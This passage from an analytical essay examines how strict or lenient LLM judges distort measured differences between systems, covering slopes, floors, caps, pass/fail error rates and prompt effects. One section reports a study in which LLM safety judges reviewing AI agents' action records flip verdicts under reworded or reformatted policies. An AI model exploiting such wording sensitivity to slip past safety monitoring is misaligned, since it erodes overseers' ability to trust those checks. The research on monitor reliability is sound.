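Experiments by Wiedmann and colleagues also show how selection can distort a comparison between two versions of the same agent. When they gave agents with the smallest LLM 20 minutes instead of 5, more runs finished but the average score fell by 0.067, on a scale where 0 is the level of the LLM alone and 1 is that of the specialist model. The extra time could have made the agents worse, or let weak runs finish that would otherwise have dropped out. The fall shrank to 0.045 when they compared only configurations with at least one finished run at every time limit, and disappeared when they required at least three. They conclude that selection caused part of the fall.

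The tasks that both systems solve are probably the easier ones, so comparing only shared successes is a poor measure of quality on hard tasks. Luck also affects which tasks count as shared successes. Across the four tasks in the main experiments, 42% of configurations finished on some of their five runs but not on others. With one run per task, a system could fail a task it usually solves, and that task would be left out of the comparison. Several runs per task would reduce this problem.

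### How other benchmarks treat failure

The strictest benchmarks give failed runs no credit, but it matters what they count as a failure and whether they still measure the quality of the failed work. In CRAFTS, the study that rebuilt Tian and colleagues' architecture, Zhang and colleagues count a request as successful only if it passes every required stage, from interpreting the request to solving the equations. They separately score how well the design matches a reference and average that score over all 82 requests. A failed run can still earn credit for its structure, and gets zero on this measure only if it produces no valid design.

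These measures sometimes rank systems differently, which a single overall score would have hidden. One rebuilt rival, based on a system called Sketch2Simulation, succeeded on 76.8% of requests, compared with 72.0% for a version of CRAFTS that used Microsoft's agent framework. But the Microsoft version matched the reference lists of units better, scoring 0.544 against 0.454.

When one task depends on another, evaluators must decide how to score it if the earlier task fails. *Large Language Models and their Awareness of Mechanics and Spatial Geometry* (Gerstmayr, Weyrer et al., 2026) tests LLMs on making flexible machine parts and then assembling them into machines such as a simplified wind turbine. If an LLM gets a part wrong, the benchmark skips the assembly and counts it as a failure. The assembly score therefore partly measures how well the LLM makes parts. Excluding the skipped assemblies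 would have been worse, because weak LLMs would then have been scored only on machines whose parts they could make.

Other benchmarks give partial credit by stage. *MetaOpenFOAM 2.0* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) scores automated simulations of fluid flow from 0 to 7. A run gets 0 if the system can't generate the grid for the calculation, 2 if the simulation runs but doesn't converge, and 3 if it reaches its planned end time. Higher scores require the system to process the results correctly, and a run gets 7 only if a human finds them flawless. A simulation that doesn't converge gets 2/7 of the maximum, or 29%, which is close to the 30% that λ = 0.3 gives. But the 2 is fixed, while Tian and colleagues' partial credit rises with the judge's rating of the design.

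An average of staged scores is hard to interpret on its own. Chen and colleagues report an average of 6.3, which could mean that 90% of runs were flawless and 10% failed at the first step, or that most runs got a 6. They also report that 86.9% of runs got a 7. The other 13.1% must then have averaged about 1.7, so most failures happened early, before the results were ready to process.

Partial credit tends to narrow the differences between systems. In *Autonomous Quantum Simulation through Large Language Model Agents*, Li, Ren and colleagues (2026) score simulations of quantum systems from 0 to 10. Code that is nearly right, with one or two bugs that an expert could easily fix, gets a 4. With the researchers' multi-agent setup, DeepSeek-V3.2 averaged 9.47 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 8.13, a difference of 13% of the scale. But 87% of DeepSeek's runs were perfect, compared with only 53% of Gemini's.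 A user who needs a finished result would care more about the share of perfect runs, while an expert willing to fix a few bugs might prefer the average score.

Li and colleagues give a zero to runs that end because the LLM produces a malformed response. They also break down the lost points by type of error, which is useful because a zero can have very different causes. Claude Opus 4.5 lost most of its points to malformed responses, while the other two LLMs lost most of theirs to coding errors and hallucinations. Better software around the LLM might fix some malformed responses without improving the LLM's physics.

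### What to report

Researchers who compare systems that sometimes fail should report the success rate separately, with the total number of tasks and a clear definition of failure. Tian and colleagues report convergence rates, which made it possible to break down their overall score.

They should also report quality on the tasks that both systems solved, and the number of those tasks. For the new method and MetaGPT, the convergence rates imply between 295 and 492 shared successes among the 1,000 tasks, assuming one final design per task. That should be plenty for a useful comparison. The new method and GPT-4o could share as few as 37, which would make that comparison much less reliable.

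If researchers also want a single overall score, they should calculate it from individual runs and show it for a range of λ. This takes little extra work because each system's average score changes linearly with λ, so a system that leads at both 0 and 1 leads at every value in between. By the formula above, the new method beats MetaGPT at both ends, and its first place among the automated systems doesn't depend on the choice of 0.3. The order of Swarm and CrewAI does depend on that choice.

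Comparing quality only on the tasks both systems solved would also help test Tian and colleagues' explanation for their small gaps. If the new method led MetaGPT by much more than five points on those tasks, then the published averages understate its advantage, and the judge's scoring would explain less of the small gap. If it still led by about five points, the difference in which tasks each system solved would be an unlikely explanation. Either the judge compresses differences, or the designs really are similar.

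## When does strictness shrink a difference between two systems?

Since equal deductions cancel, a strict judge shrinks the gap between two systems only if it takes more points off the better one. Suppose system A deserves 60 out of 100 and system B deserves 70. If the judge takes 15 points off A and 20 off B, the lead falls from 10 to 5. In general,

measured gap = true gap − (severity toward B − severity toward A).

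Whether strictness shrinks a difference therefore depends on how the judge's harshness changes as the work gets better, not on its average harshness. A judge may be harsher on better work because its scores rise too slowly with quality, because they hit the end of the scale, or because a rule in the prompt caps them.

### A linear model of a judge

The simplest model of a judge is a straight line with some noise:

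score = a + b × quality + noise.

Here a is a fixed shift that applies to every output, b is the slope, and the noise is random variation that averages to zero. If a and b are the same for both systems, A's average score should be a + 60b and B's should be a + 70b. Subtracting A's average from B's removes a and leaves a gap of 10b.

| Judge | a | b | A's score | B's score | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
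| Accurate | 0 | 1 | 60 | 70 | 10 |
| Harsh | −15 | 1 | 45 | 55 | 10 |
| Harsh and compressing | 0 | 0.5 | 30 | 35 | 5 |
| Generous and compressing | 40 | 0.5 | 70 | 75 | 5 |

The generous judge in the last row gives both systems more than they deserve, and it still halves the gap.

In this model, the severity toward an output of quality q is (1 − b)q − a. Severity is the same for every output when b is 1 and grows with quality when b is below 1. The judges that Sunkavalli audited showed this second pattern on Brazilian exam essays scored from 0 to 1,000. On average, they gave the weakest fifth of essays 62 points more than human graders did and the strongest fifth 216 points fewer, so the gap between those two groups shrank by 278 points.

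The slope can also be above 1. In *A Memorization Floor for LLM Refinement of Decompiled Code* (2026), a human and an LLM judge rated 20 pairs of programs. Each pair had the raw output of a decompiler, which turns machine code back into readable code, and a version that an LLM had cleaned up. Each rater preferred the cleaned-up version in at least 18 pairs, but the gap between the two versions' scores was 2.8 times as large for the judge. Almost all of the disagreement was about the weaker version, the raw output, which the judge scored more harshly than the human did. With only one human rater, it is hard to know whose gap was closer to the truth.

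A real judge's slope may also vary along the scale. *Two Ways to De-Bias an LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) tests correction methods on an artificial judge whose average score is about 0.7 points too low on a scale from 1 to 5. Leaving out noise and a bonus for some wordy outputs, its formula is

score = −0.5 + 0.85 × quality + 0.4 × tanh(0.9 × (quality − 3)).

The paper describes this judge as compressing scores with a slope of about 0.85, but the last term, an S-shaped curve, makes the slope steeper near the middle of the scale. Raising quality from 3 to 4 raises the score by 1.14, while raising it from 4 to 5 raises the score by 0.94. Whether this strict judge shrinks a difference therefore depends on the slope between the two systems being compared. It would exaggerate the gap between two average systems and slightly understate the gap between two good ones.

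### What compression costs

Compression alone loses no information. If a judge halves every difference, anyone who knows this can double the measured gap to get the true one. Whether compression makes differences harder to detect depends on whether the noise shrinks as well.

Suppose researchers run both systems on the same tasks and want an 80% chance of detecting the gap with the usual 5% significance test. They need about

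n = 7.85 × (s / measured gap)²

tasks, where s is the standard deviation of the difference between the two systems' scores from task to task. With a true gap of 4 points and an s of 20, they need 196 tasks. If the judge halves both the gap and s, they still need 196, and the judge has only changed the units. If it halves the gap but leaves s at 20, they need 785. When the noise stays the same, the number of tasks grows as 1/b², so a slope of 0.5 requires four times as many.

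Real judges probably fall between these cases. Part of s comes from true variation in quality across tasks, since B may be much better than A on one task and worse on another. Compression shrinks this part too. The rest comes from the judge's own inconsistency, which may not shrink. If the two parts have standard deviations of 16 and 12 points, s is 20. Halving only the first part reduces s to 14.4, and the researchers need about 408 tasks, roughly twice as many as before. A fourfold increase is therefore most realistic for a judge whose scores vary a lot when it regrades the same output.

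Small differences take many items to detect, even without compression. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) uses a similar formula to plan a test of how often safety judges change their verdicts. If the starting rate is 5%, it takes at least 185 items to detect an increase of 5 percentage points, and 477 to detect an increase of 3.

In the worst case, a judge's scores contain almost no information about a dimension. *Who Drifted* (2026) fits a line that predicts a strong judge's scores from those of a cheaper one. On helpfulness, the slope was about 1, so the cheap judge's scores needed only a constant shift. On verbosity, it was about 0, so the cheap judge's scores were nearly useless for predicting the strong judge's. This slope runs in the opposite direction to b, so a cheap judge that halved every difference without adding noise would have a slope of 2. Doubling the differences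 between that judge's scores would fix the problem, but no rescaling can fix a slope of 0.

Adding more tasks doesn't remove every kind of noise. Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, analyzed 350,000 scores that nine LLM judges gave to dozens of systems on a scale from 0 to 5. Some of the noise came from particular combinations of system and task, and this averages out over many tasks. But some came from combinations of system and judge. One judge may favor a particular system more than other judges do, and having it score more answers won't average this out.

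With a single judge and the usual number of tasks, the smallest difference that Anand considers detectable ranged from 0.41 to 1.24 points across four sets of tasks. With unlimited tasks, the range would have been 0.40 to 1.09. The median of 60 improvements that Anand collected from published papers was only 0.28 points. The panel included a deliberately weak judge, so these limits are probably higher than they would be for a panel of good current judges. But the limits are in the judge's own points. If a judge has a slope of 0.5, a detectable difference of 0.6 points in its scores requires a difference of 1.2 points in quality.

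Pairwise comparison can also shrink differences. *The Format is the Filter* (Gondara, Novikova and colleagues, 2026) treats a comparison as undecided, and counts it as half a win, unless the same output wins in both orders. The paper notes that judges with more undecided comparisons pull every win rate toward 50%. If B wins 60% of the decided comparisons and 20% of all comparisons are undecided, B's win rate is 0.8 × 60% + 0.2 × 50% = 58%, so its lead over an even split falls from 10 points to 8.

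*The Resolution Blind Spot* (2026) drops the undecided comparisons instead, which keeps the 60% but leaves fewer comparisons to estimate it from. With either method, researchers need about 25% more prompts if 20% of comparisons are undecided. In that study, 15% to 23% of comparisons between closely matched models were undecided. At those rates, a test with 144 prompts could reliably detect a win rate of about 63%, but detecting one of 53% would take 2,737 prompts.

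### Floors, rounding and caps

A linear judge shrinks every gap by the same factor. Floors, rounding and caps can erase some gaps and leave others unchanged. Once two different outputs have the same score, no later calculation on that score can separate them. The next table gives examples on a 1-to-5 scale.

| Rule | Quality of the two outputs | Scores | True gap | Measured gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
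| Take off 2 points, with a minimum of 1 | 2.2 and 2.9 | 1 and 1 | 0.7 | 0 |
| Round to a whole number | 3.6 and 4.4 | 4 and 4 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Round to a whole number | 3.4 and 3.6 | 3 and 4 | 0.2 | 1 |
| Give at most 3 without specific evidence | 3.4 and 3.9 | 3 and 3 | 0.5 | 0 |

The first row shows the floor effect described earlier. Lenient judges shrink differences in the same way at the top of the scale. In *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025), for example, the judges often gave the preferred response more than 8 out of 10 and the rejected one only slightly less. A stricter rubric could help such a judge by leaving more room at the top. Subtracting points after the judge has scored the outputs wouldn't help, because tied outputs would stay tied.

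Rounding distorts averages less than the table suggests. When scores vary from task to task, some fall just below a rounding boundary, and a small improvement pushes a few of them over it. Suppose a system's scores before rounding are normally distributed with a standard deviation of half a point. Rounding to whole numbers then changes the system's average by no more than about 0.002 points. Rounding also adds some noise, but running about a third more tasks would make up for it.

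Rounding shrinks the gap between two systems' averages when each system's scores barely vary. If the systems average 3.6 and 4.4 with a standard deviation of only 0.1, most of their scores round to 4. The averages after rounding are 3.84 and 4.16, so the gap falls from 0.8 to 0.32.

Judges may still give coarse scores on a finer scale. When Gondara and colleagues asked three judges for scores from 0 to 100, between 75% and 99.6% of the scores were multiples of five. The resulting ties are a bigger problem when the score is used to pick one output than when researchers average it over many tasks. The tree search in Tian and colleagues' system picks one design for each request, so it could miss a better design that the judge scored the same as a worse one.

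The judge's probabilities can sometimes separate answers with tied scores. Suppose a judge has a 90% chance of giving one answer a 4 and a 10% chance of giving it a 5. For a second answer, the chances are 60% and 40%. If the evaluator records only the most likely score, both answers get a 4. *TrustJudge* averages the possible scores, weighted by their probabilities, so the first gets 4.1 and the second gets 4.4.

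The effect of a cap is harder to predict because it depends on which outputs the cap applies to. The cap in the table comes from the strict prompt for Korean essays in *Beyond Consensus*. The lenient prompt in the same study has a matching rule that gives essays with no obvious flaws a score of 3 or above, which can hide differences between weak essays.

Suppose every output from system A deserves a 3.4, every output from system B deserves a 3.9, and the judge doesn't round scores but gives a 3 to any output without specific evidence. The true gap is 0.5.

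| A's outputs with evidence | B's outputs with evidence | A's average | B's average | Measured gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 40% | 3.16 | 3.36 | 0.20 |
| 40% | 70% | 3.16 | 3.63 | 0.47 |
| 10% | 90% | 3.04 | 3.81 | 0.77 |
| 90% | 10% | 3.36 | 3.09 | −0.27 |

The cap shrinks the gap most clearly when both systems leave out the evidence equally often. If the better system also documents its work more often, the cap can leave the gap almost unchanged or even widen it. If the worse system documents its work much more often, it scores higher. We need to know how often each system triggered the cap to tell how the cap changed the gap.

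### Judges that only pass or fail an output

Many judges don't give a score at all, only a pass or a fail. The linear model still applies, and here the slope has a simple formula. A judge's sensitivity is the share of good outputs that it passes, and its specificity is the share of bad outputs that it fails. If a share θ of a system's outputs is good, the judge will pass

sensitivity × θ + (1 − specificity) × (1 − θ)

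of them. Collecting the terms with θ gives

pass rate = (1 − specificity) + (sensitivity + specificity − 1) × θ.

The first part is the same for both systems, so it cancels when we subtract one pass rate from the other:

measured gap = true gap × (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

*Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025) describes such a judge as a "linear filter". Its slope, which statisticians call Youden's J, equals 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that passes outputs at random. The slope is 1 minus the sum of the two error rates, so wrongly failing good outputs and wrongly passing bad ones shrink the gap equally.

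The next table compares four invented judges on two systems with true pass rates of 50% and 60%. The last column gives the number of tasks needed per system for an 80% chance of detecting the gap, assuming each system gets its own random sample of tasks.

| Judge | Sensitivity | Specificity | A's pass rate | B's pass rate | Gap in points | Tasks needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 1.00 | 1.00 | 50.0% | 60.0% | 10.0 | 380 |
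| Balanced | 0.95 | 0.80 | 57.5% | 65.0% | 7.5 | 660 |
| Strict | 0.55 | 0.99 | 28.0% | 33.4% | 5.4 | 1,140 |
| Lenient | 0.98 | 0.40 | 79.0% | 82.8% | 3.8 | 1,680 |

The strict judge shrinks the measured gap more than the balanced judge does, but less than the lenient one. Its errors add up to 46%, and nearly all of them are good outputs that it fails. The lenient judge's errors add up to 62%, and nearly all of them are bad outputs that it passes.

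The strict judge needs about 1.7 times as many tasks as the balanced one to detect the same difference. The difference in slope alone would make this 1.9, but pass rates near 30% vary a little less than pass rates near 60%. Dividing the measured gap by the slope would restore its size but wouldn't reduce the number of tasks needed, because the division magnifies the noise by the same factor (Fiedler, 2026, *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*).

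The strict judge does better on ratios. B's true pass rate is 20% higher than A's, and the strict judge measures it as 19% higher, compared with 13% for the balanced judge and 5% for the lenient one. The strict judge almost never passes a bad output, so both of its pass rates are close to 55% of the true ones, and that factor cancels in a ratio. Using this judge could therefore understate a relative improvement only slightly, but it would shrink a gap in percentage points by nearly half.

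How strict a judge looks is again a poor guide to its slope. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) show in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* that an imperfect judge's pass rates tend to be too high for systems with low true accuracy and too low for those with high accuracy. The balanced judge's pass rate matches true accuracy at 80%. It passes 57.5% of answers from a system that is 50% accurate, which looks lenient, and 87.5% from one that is 90% accurate, which looks slightly strict, but its slope is 0.75 in both cases.

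### Are real judges like this?

Fiedler tested two LLM judges on multiple-choice questions in several subjects. Two smaller models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, answered the questions. The judges then saw each model's reasoning without its final answer and decided whether the reasoning led to the correct answer. Since the questions have an answer key, Fiedler could calculate each judge's error rates. Some of these rates resemble those of the invented judges, as the next table shows. The ranges in the table cover the results for both smaller models.

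| Judge and subject | Sensitivity | Specificity | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B on math (balanced) | 0.88–0.92 | 0.75–0.76 | 0.64–0.67 |
| Gemma 4 31B on engineering (strict) | 0.48–0.51 | 0.89–0.92 | 0.37–0.43 |
| Mistral Large on law (lenient) | 0.84–0.86 | 0.28–0.34 | 0.14–0.18 |

The order is the same as in the invented example, but this isn't a controlled test of strictness because the subjects differ. Gemma 4 used the same prompt for math and engineering, so its strictness seems to come from the subject rather than an instruction.

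Another paper titled *Beyond Consensus*, published in 2025, also found very lenient LLM judges. When tested on feedback about 366 incorrect student programs, they recognized more than 96% of the valid feedback but less than 25% of the invalid feedback. A judge with those rates would show less than a quarter of the true gap between two systems. Making it stricter could well increase the measured gap.

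However, stricter scoring helps only up to a point. Suppose a judge gives each output a hidden score and passes those above a threshold. The hidden scores of good and bad outputs each follow a normal distribution, and the good ones average two standard deviations higher. With the threshold at the average of the bad outputs, the judge passes 98% of the good outputs and 50% of the bad ones, so the measured difference between two systems is 48% of the true difference in their shares of good outputs. This rises to 68% with the threshold halfway between the two averages, then falls back to 48% at the average of the good outputs and to 16% one standard deviation above that. Telling a judge to be strict can therefore improve the measurement if the judge was lenient, but worsen it if the judge was already balanced.

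Collot and colleagues recommend setting the threshold where Youden's J is highest, and they warn that accuracy can favor the wrong judge. In one of their examples, a judge they call "overly conservative" recognized only 20% of the positive cases but made no mistakes on the negative ones. It would shrink a difference of 10 percentage points between two systems to 2. Because 80% of the cases were negative, its accuracy was still 84%, slightly higher than the 83% of a judge with a better J.

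### When the judge treats the two systems differently

All of these formulas assume that the judge has the same a and b, or the same error rates, for both systems. Without that assumption, the measured gap can have the wrong sign. *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (Schultzberg, 2026) gives an example in which a new version raises the true pass rate from 63% to 65%. A judge with a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.95 for both versions should show a gain of 0.85 × 2 = 1.7 points. But if its sensitivity to the new version is only 0.87, it wrongly fails another 3% of that version's good outputs, which lowers the measured pass rate by 0.03 × 65 = 1.95 points. The judge then shows a loss of 0.25 points instead of a gain, and running more tasks would reduce the uncertainty in this result without correcting the error.

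A strict judge could easily make this kind of error. If the new version gives shorter answers that are just as correct, a judge that requires every step to be written out will fail more of them. Fiedler found a much larger reversal in biology, where both judges passed about 75% of Gemma 3's correct reasoning but about 98% of Qwen's. Gemma 3 was 4.8 points more accurate, but its pass rates were about 12 points lower.

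### When is strictness a good explanation for a small gap?

Strictness is a good explanation for a shrunken difference when there is evidence that the judge was harsher on the better system's work. The most direct evidence is a slope below 1 when the judge's scores are plotted against human scores at the two systems' quality levels. Other evidence includes a large share of scores at the bottom of the scale or a score cap that both systems often triggered. For a judge that passes or fails outputs, the evidence would be that it often fails good ones.

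Strictness shrinks the measured difference between two systems when the judge is harsher on the better one. A low average score or a prompt that asks for strictness doesn't show that this happened. The effect also depends on the judge used for comparison, since a lenient judge may produce an even smaller gap.

Under the model, strictness can't have hidden a true gap of more than 19.3 points in the chemical process study. If the judge was strict toward both systems, MetaGPT's designs deserved at least their weighted average of 80.7, and the new method's deserved at most 100. The gap could be 19.3 points only if the new method's designs were perfect and the judge scored MetaGPT's accurately. For a true gap of 10 points, the judge would have had to take 5 more points off the new method's designs than off MetaGPT's.

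Noise is unlikely to be the main problem in that study. With 1,000 tasks and the same s of 20 points as before, the standard error of the gap would be about 0.6 points, so a five-point gap would be very unlikely to arise by chance. Tian and colleagues had enough tasks to detect a compressed gap, but they could not have learned how much larger the true gap was by adding more tasks of the same kind.

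## What happens to scores when a judge is told to be strict?

When researchers tell a judge to be strict, its scores usually fall, but the size of the drop varies widely between models. The ranking of the outputs tends to change much less. It is harder to say whether the instruction also shrinks the differences between scores, because few researchers report the spread of scores under each prompt.

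The most useful experiments have the same judge model score the same outputs under different prompts. Any change in the scores must then come from the prompt or from the judge's inconsistency.

### The same texts under strict, neutral and lenient prompts

Song, Kim and colleagues ran the most direct test in *Beyond Consensus*, the 2026 study with the strict prompt for Korean essays. Six models (GPT-4o-mini, three sizes of Google's Gemma 3 and two sizes of Alibaba's Qwen3.5) scored 600 of these essays and 700 English news summaries on several criteria, each from 1 to 5. The researchers compared the models' scores with the average score from two human graders for each essay and three for each summary.

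The strict essay prompt tells the judge to presume flaws, cap scores that lack specific evidence, and consider a 1 or 2 for any major flaw. The strict summary prompt reads, "Default assumption: the summary has flaws. Prove otherwise." The lenient prompts encourage the judge to give the work the benefit of the doubt.

The next table gives averages over the six models. The error is the root-mean-square distance from the human scores, which gives extra weight to large misses.

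| | Essays: average score | Error | Rank correlation | Summaries: average score | Error | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human graders | 3.486 | | | 4.285 | | |
| Neutral prompt | 3.345 | 0.644 | 0.504 | 3.935 | 0.682 | 0.458 |
| Strict prompt | 2.733 | 0.973 | 0.499 | 3.672 | 0.884 | 0.447 |
| Lenient prompt | 3.572 | 0.582 | 0.478 | 4.228 | 0.498 | 0.417 |

The strict prompt lowered the average score by 0.61 points on essays and 0.26 on summaries. The error rose by about half on essays and by 30% on summaries, but the rank correlation with human scores fell only slightly, and the drops were not statistically significant (p = 0.54 and 0.21).

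Based on the six models' squared errors, the drop in the average score accounts for roughly 90% of the extra error on essays and 60% on summaries. Adding a constant to every score would remove this part of the error without changing the gap between two systems.

Song and colleagues conclude that the lenient prompt had only about a tenth of the strict prompt's effect, but they measured both effects against human scores. The strict prompt's scores differed from the human scores by −0.754 on essays and −0.613 on summaries, and the lenient prompt's by +0.086 and −0.057. The neutral judge already scored below the humans, so this comparison attributes some of the judge's existing severity to the strict prompt. Compared with the neutral judge, the lenient prompt raised scores by 0.23 on essays and 0.29 on summaries. The increase on summaries was slightly larger than the decrease from the strict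 prompt, possibly because the "neutral" summary prompt already called the judge a "strict and consistent evaluator".

The lenient prompt also had the lowest error on both tasks, because the humans scored generously too. But its rank correlation with the human scores was slightly lower than the other prompts' on both tasks. A researcher who chose a prompt by error alone would have picked the one that ranked the texts worst.

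The effect of the strict prompt varied widely between models, which the averages don't show. Under the neutral prompt, GPT-4o-mini and the largest Gemma model were about equally accurate on essays, with errors of 0.52 and 0.53. The strict prompt raised Gemma's error to 0.58 and GPT-4o-mini's to 1.20. Its small effect on rank correlation also varied in direction, with improvements for three of the six models on essays and two of the six on summaries.

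These results don't show whether the strict prompt compressed the scores. *Beyond Consensus* reports no standard deviations, and no separate averages for the seven systems that wrote the summaries. A rank correlation doesn't measure the spacing between scores, and the error doesn't reliably show how widely they spread. If a judge's scores have the same average as the human scores and a correlation of 0.5 with them, its error will be about the same whether its scores spread as widely as the human ones or hardly vary at all.

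Even if the strict scores did bunch together, strictness might not be the reason, because only the neutral prompts include an instruction to use the full range from 1 to 5.

### Why a strict judge pulls a lenient one down

One way to balance a strict judge is to pair it with a lenient one. Song and colleagues had the same model play both roles. The two judges first scored each text separately, then saw each other's scores and reasons and could revise their own over four more rounds. The final score was the average of the two judges' scores.

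If the strict and lenient judges had equal influence, their debate should end near the midpoint of the scores that the two prompts give on their own. That midpoint is 3.15 for essays and 3.95 for summaries, but the debates ended lower, at 2.90 and 3.83. For one of the Qwen models, the gap between the two judges shrank from a full point to less than a tenth of a point after one exchange, but their scores converged well below the human score.

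The instructions for revising scores probably explain much of this. The strict judge may accept only strengths that it can verify in the text. The lenient judge must accept real flaws and lower any high score it gave without evidence. Pointing to a grammatical error is much easier than proving that an argument is good enough for a 4, so the strict judge has an advantage. Under the essay prompts, the strict judge also may, but need not, raise scores that were too low. The summary prompts are more even on this point, and those debates ended closer to the midpoint, though the tasks differ in other ways too.

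Two further experiments suggest that the roles matter more than the debate. When both judges had neutral prompts, the debate's final scores were within 0.1 points of the single neutral judge's on both tasks. When the researchers kept the strict and lenient roles but hid each judge's scores from the other, the averages fell even further, to 2.77 and 3.67, so the lenient judge was not just copying the strict judge's low scores.

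The debates between strict and lenient judges also reduced the rank correlation to 0.424 on essays and 0.409 on summaries, a larger loss than the strict prompt alone caused. Using two different models didn't reliably help. The error on essays was 0.75 when the largest Gemma model was the strict judge and the smaller Qwen model was the lenient one, but 1.14 when they swapped roles. A researcher who wants a compromise between two standards would do better to average the scores without a debate, because the average is by definition the midpoint.

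### Detailed prompts can make a judge stricter

Vaugrante and Hagendorff varied how detailed their prompts were, not how strict they told the judges to be. They tested 60 judge designs, combining ten models, three prompts and two levels of reasoning effort. For each of 600 difficult exam questions, every judge saw a model's answer and the verified answer, and decided whether the model was right. The shortest prompt contained little more than the task. The longest added classification principles, a step-by-step procedure and more examples.

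The leniency rate is the share of a judge's errors that are wrong answers it accepted. It fell from 81.3% with the shortest prompt to 52.4% with the longest, and nine of the ten models became stricter. This change involves few answers, because the judges were right 96.5% of the time on average and made only about 21 errors on 600 answers.

| | Wrong answers accepted | Correct answers rejected | Total errors |
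|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest prompt | about 17 | about 4 | about 21 |
| Longest prompt | about 11 | about 10 | about 21 |

These counts assume that the judge is equally accurate with both prompts, which is roughly what the researchers found. With the longest prompt, the judge passes about 12 fewer answers, so its pass rate falls by only 2 percentage points. If half of the answers were correct, the slope would be 0.93 with either prompt, because the judge would reject more correct answers but pass fewer incorrect ones by the same number. Both prompts would then shrink the difference between two systems by the same amount.

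If at least 90% of the judge designs agreed on an answer, their verdict became the correct label, and the researchers resolved the other 47 cases by hand. Some "errors" may therefore be correct verdicts that most of the judges missed. The task was also unusually easy, since the judge mostly had to compare two answers. Changing how strict the judge is would probably matter more for essays or process designs, where many outputs are borderline.

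### The same role can affect one model and not another

*SLMJury* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026) tested small models as judges with explicit roles. The strict judge is a "highly critical academic reviewer" who penalizes vagueness and missing steps, and lowers the score when uncertain. The lenient judge is a supportive teacher who gives partial credit. Five models took on these roles and checked answers to mathematics, science and general reasoning questions against an answer key. They gave either a one-word verdict or a longer response with reasoning. Each combination of model, role and response length produced nearly 65,000 verdicts. The next table shows the accuracy of some of the models.

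| Judge | Response | No role | Strict | Lenient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-mini | With reasoning | 87.6% | 75.7% | 86.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | With reasoning | 83.7% | 78.3% | 81.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | One word | 86.8% | 86.7% | 76.6% |
| Qwen3-4B | One word | 87.6% | 89.0% | 89.7% |
| Qwen3-14B | One word | 89.5% | 89.4% | 89.4% |

The strict role lowered Phi-4-mini's accuracy by 11.9 points when it reasoned before answering but barely affected Qwen3-14B. Both the strict and lenient roles improved Qwen3-4B's accuracy, so the improvement probably had little to do with strictness.

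Conflicting instructions may explain some of the damage. The basic prompt tells the judge to look only at the final answer and ignore the reasoning, but the strict role tells it to penalize missing steps. A judge that follows the role could reject a correct answer because the student skipped a step. A longer response gives the judge more room to justify that rejection, and Laddha and colleagues suggest something similar.

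These figures are for accuracy, so they combine correct answers that the judge rejected with wrong ones that it accepted. Laddha and colleagues believe that the strict Phi-4-mini rejected correct answers. The answers came from two models that were right about 82% and 63% of the time, so about 73% of all answers were correct. If all of the judge's extra errors were rejections of correct answers, its sensitivity would have fallen by 11.9 / 0.73, or about 16 percentage points, which would lower the slope by 0.16. The 19-point difference between the two models would then shrink by another 3 points, a modest loss for the worst case in the study.

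### Strict rules can change what counts as a failure

The largest changes in scores come from rewriting the standard itself. In *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, Weng, Feng and Xie had each of five judges assess 200 records of AI agents' actions under two written safety policies. The strict policy used phrases such as "must not" and counted any violation. The lenient policy covered the same risks but used phrases such as "should avoid" and counted only clear and significant violations.

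| Judge | Verdicts that changed | From unsafe to safe | From safe to unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 70.5% | 141 | 0 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 61.5% | 122 | 1 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 59.0% | 118 | 0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 35.0% | 70 | 0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 32.0% | 64 | 0 |

Of the 516 verdict changes, 515 were in the expected direction, which is strong evidence that judges respond to how strict a policy is. But it is unclear whether they changed the right number of verdicts. The same change in wording affected more than twice as many of DeepSeek's verdicts as Claude's, and there is no human benchmark for how many should have changed.

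The rates would probably be lower in ordinary use, because the researchers deliberately chose many ambiguous records, on which human labels differed between a strict and a lenient standard. Such records made up half of their main sample but only about 10% of the original dataset. If half of the 200 records here were also ambiguous, DeepSeek changed its verdict on at least 41 of the clear ones.

Changing the policy can alter a comparison even if the judge makes no mistakes. Suppose a strict policy counts every violation and a lenient one counts only serious violations. Three invented agents have these results:

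| Agent | Tasks with only minor violations | Tasks with serious violations | Unsafe under strict policy | Unsafe under lenient policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 5% | 45% | 5% |
| B | 10% | 5% | 15% | 5% |
| C | 30% | 15% | 45% | 15% |

Systems A and B differ by 30 points under the strict policy but tie under the lenient one. A and C tie under the strict policy but differ by 10 points under the lenient one. Neither policy always shrinks differences. They measure different things, and the right choice depends on whether minor violations matter to the user.

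Judges can also become stricter or more lenient by accident. When Weng and colleagues moved the exceptions in a policy to the front without changing its meaning, up to 9.1% more verdicts changed than when they reran the same prompt. GPT-5.6 Sol, the most capable of the five judges, showed no such increase. Adding irrelevant details such as version numbers and review notes changed 2.5% to 10.5% of verdicts, mostly from safe to unsafe. The researchers suggest that judges treat these details as a sign of a stricter standard. Two papers that use the same rules could therefore report different pass rates because one formatted the rules like an official document.

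### The case for a harsh judge

People sometimes make a judge harsher because a neutral one praises everything. In *LLM-as-a-Judge*, Michael Overton describes having this problem when he used OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS 120B to grade explanations that four models had written for a sentiment analysis task. His first prompt asked the judge to be very critical, but the judgments were still very "nice", and all four models averaged 5.00 out of 5 on relevance.

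Overton then added three reminders to be harsh, including "Act as an extremely harsh, but fair evaluator." The new prompt kept the instruction not to invent faults. Unlike the strict prompts for essays and summaries, it didn't tell the judge to assume flaws or cap any scores.

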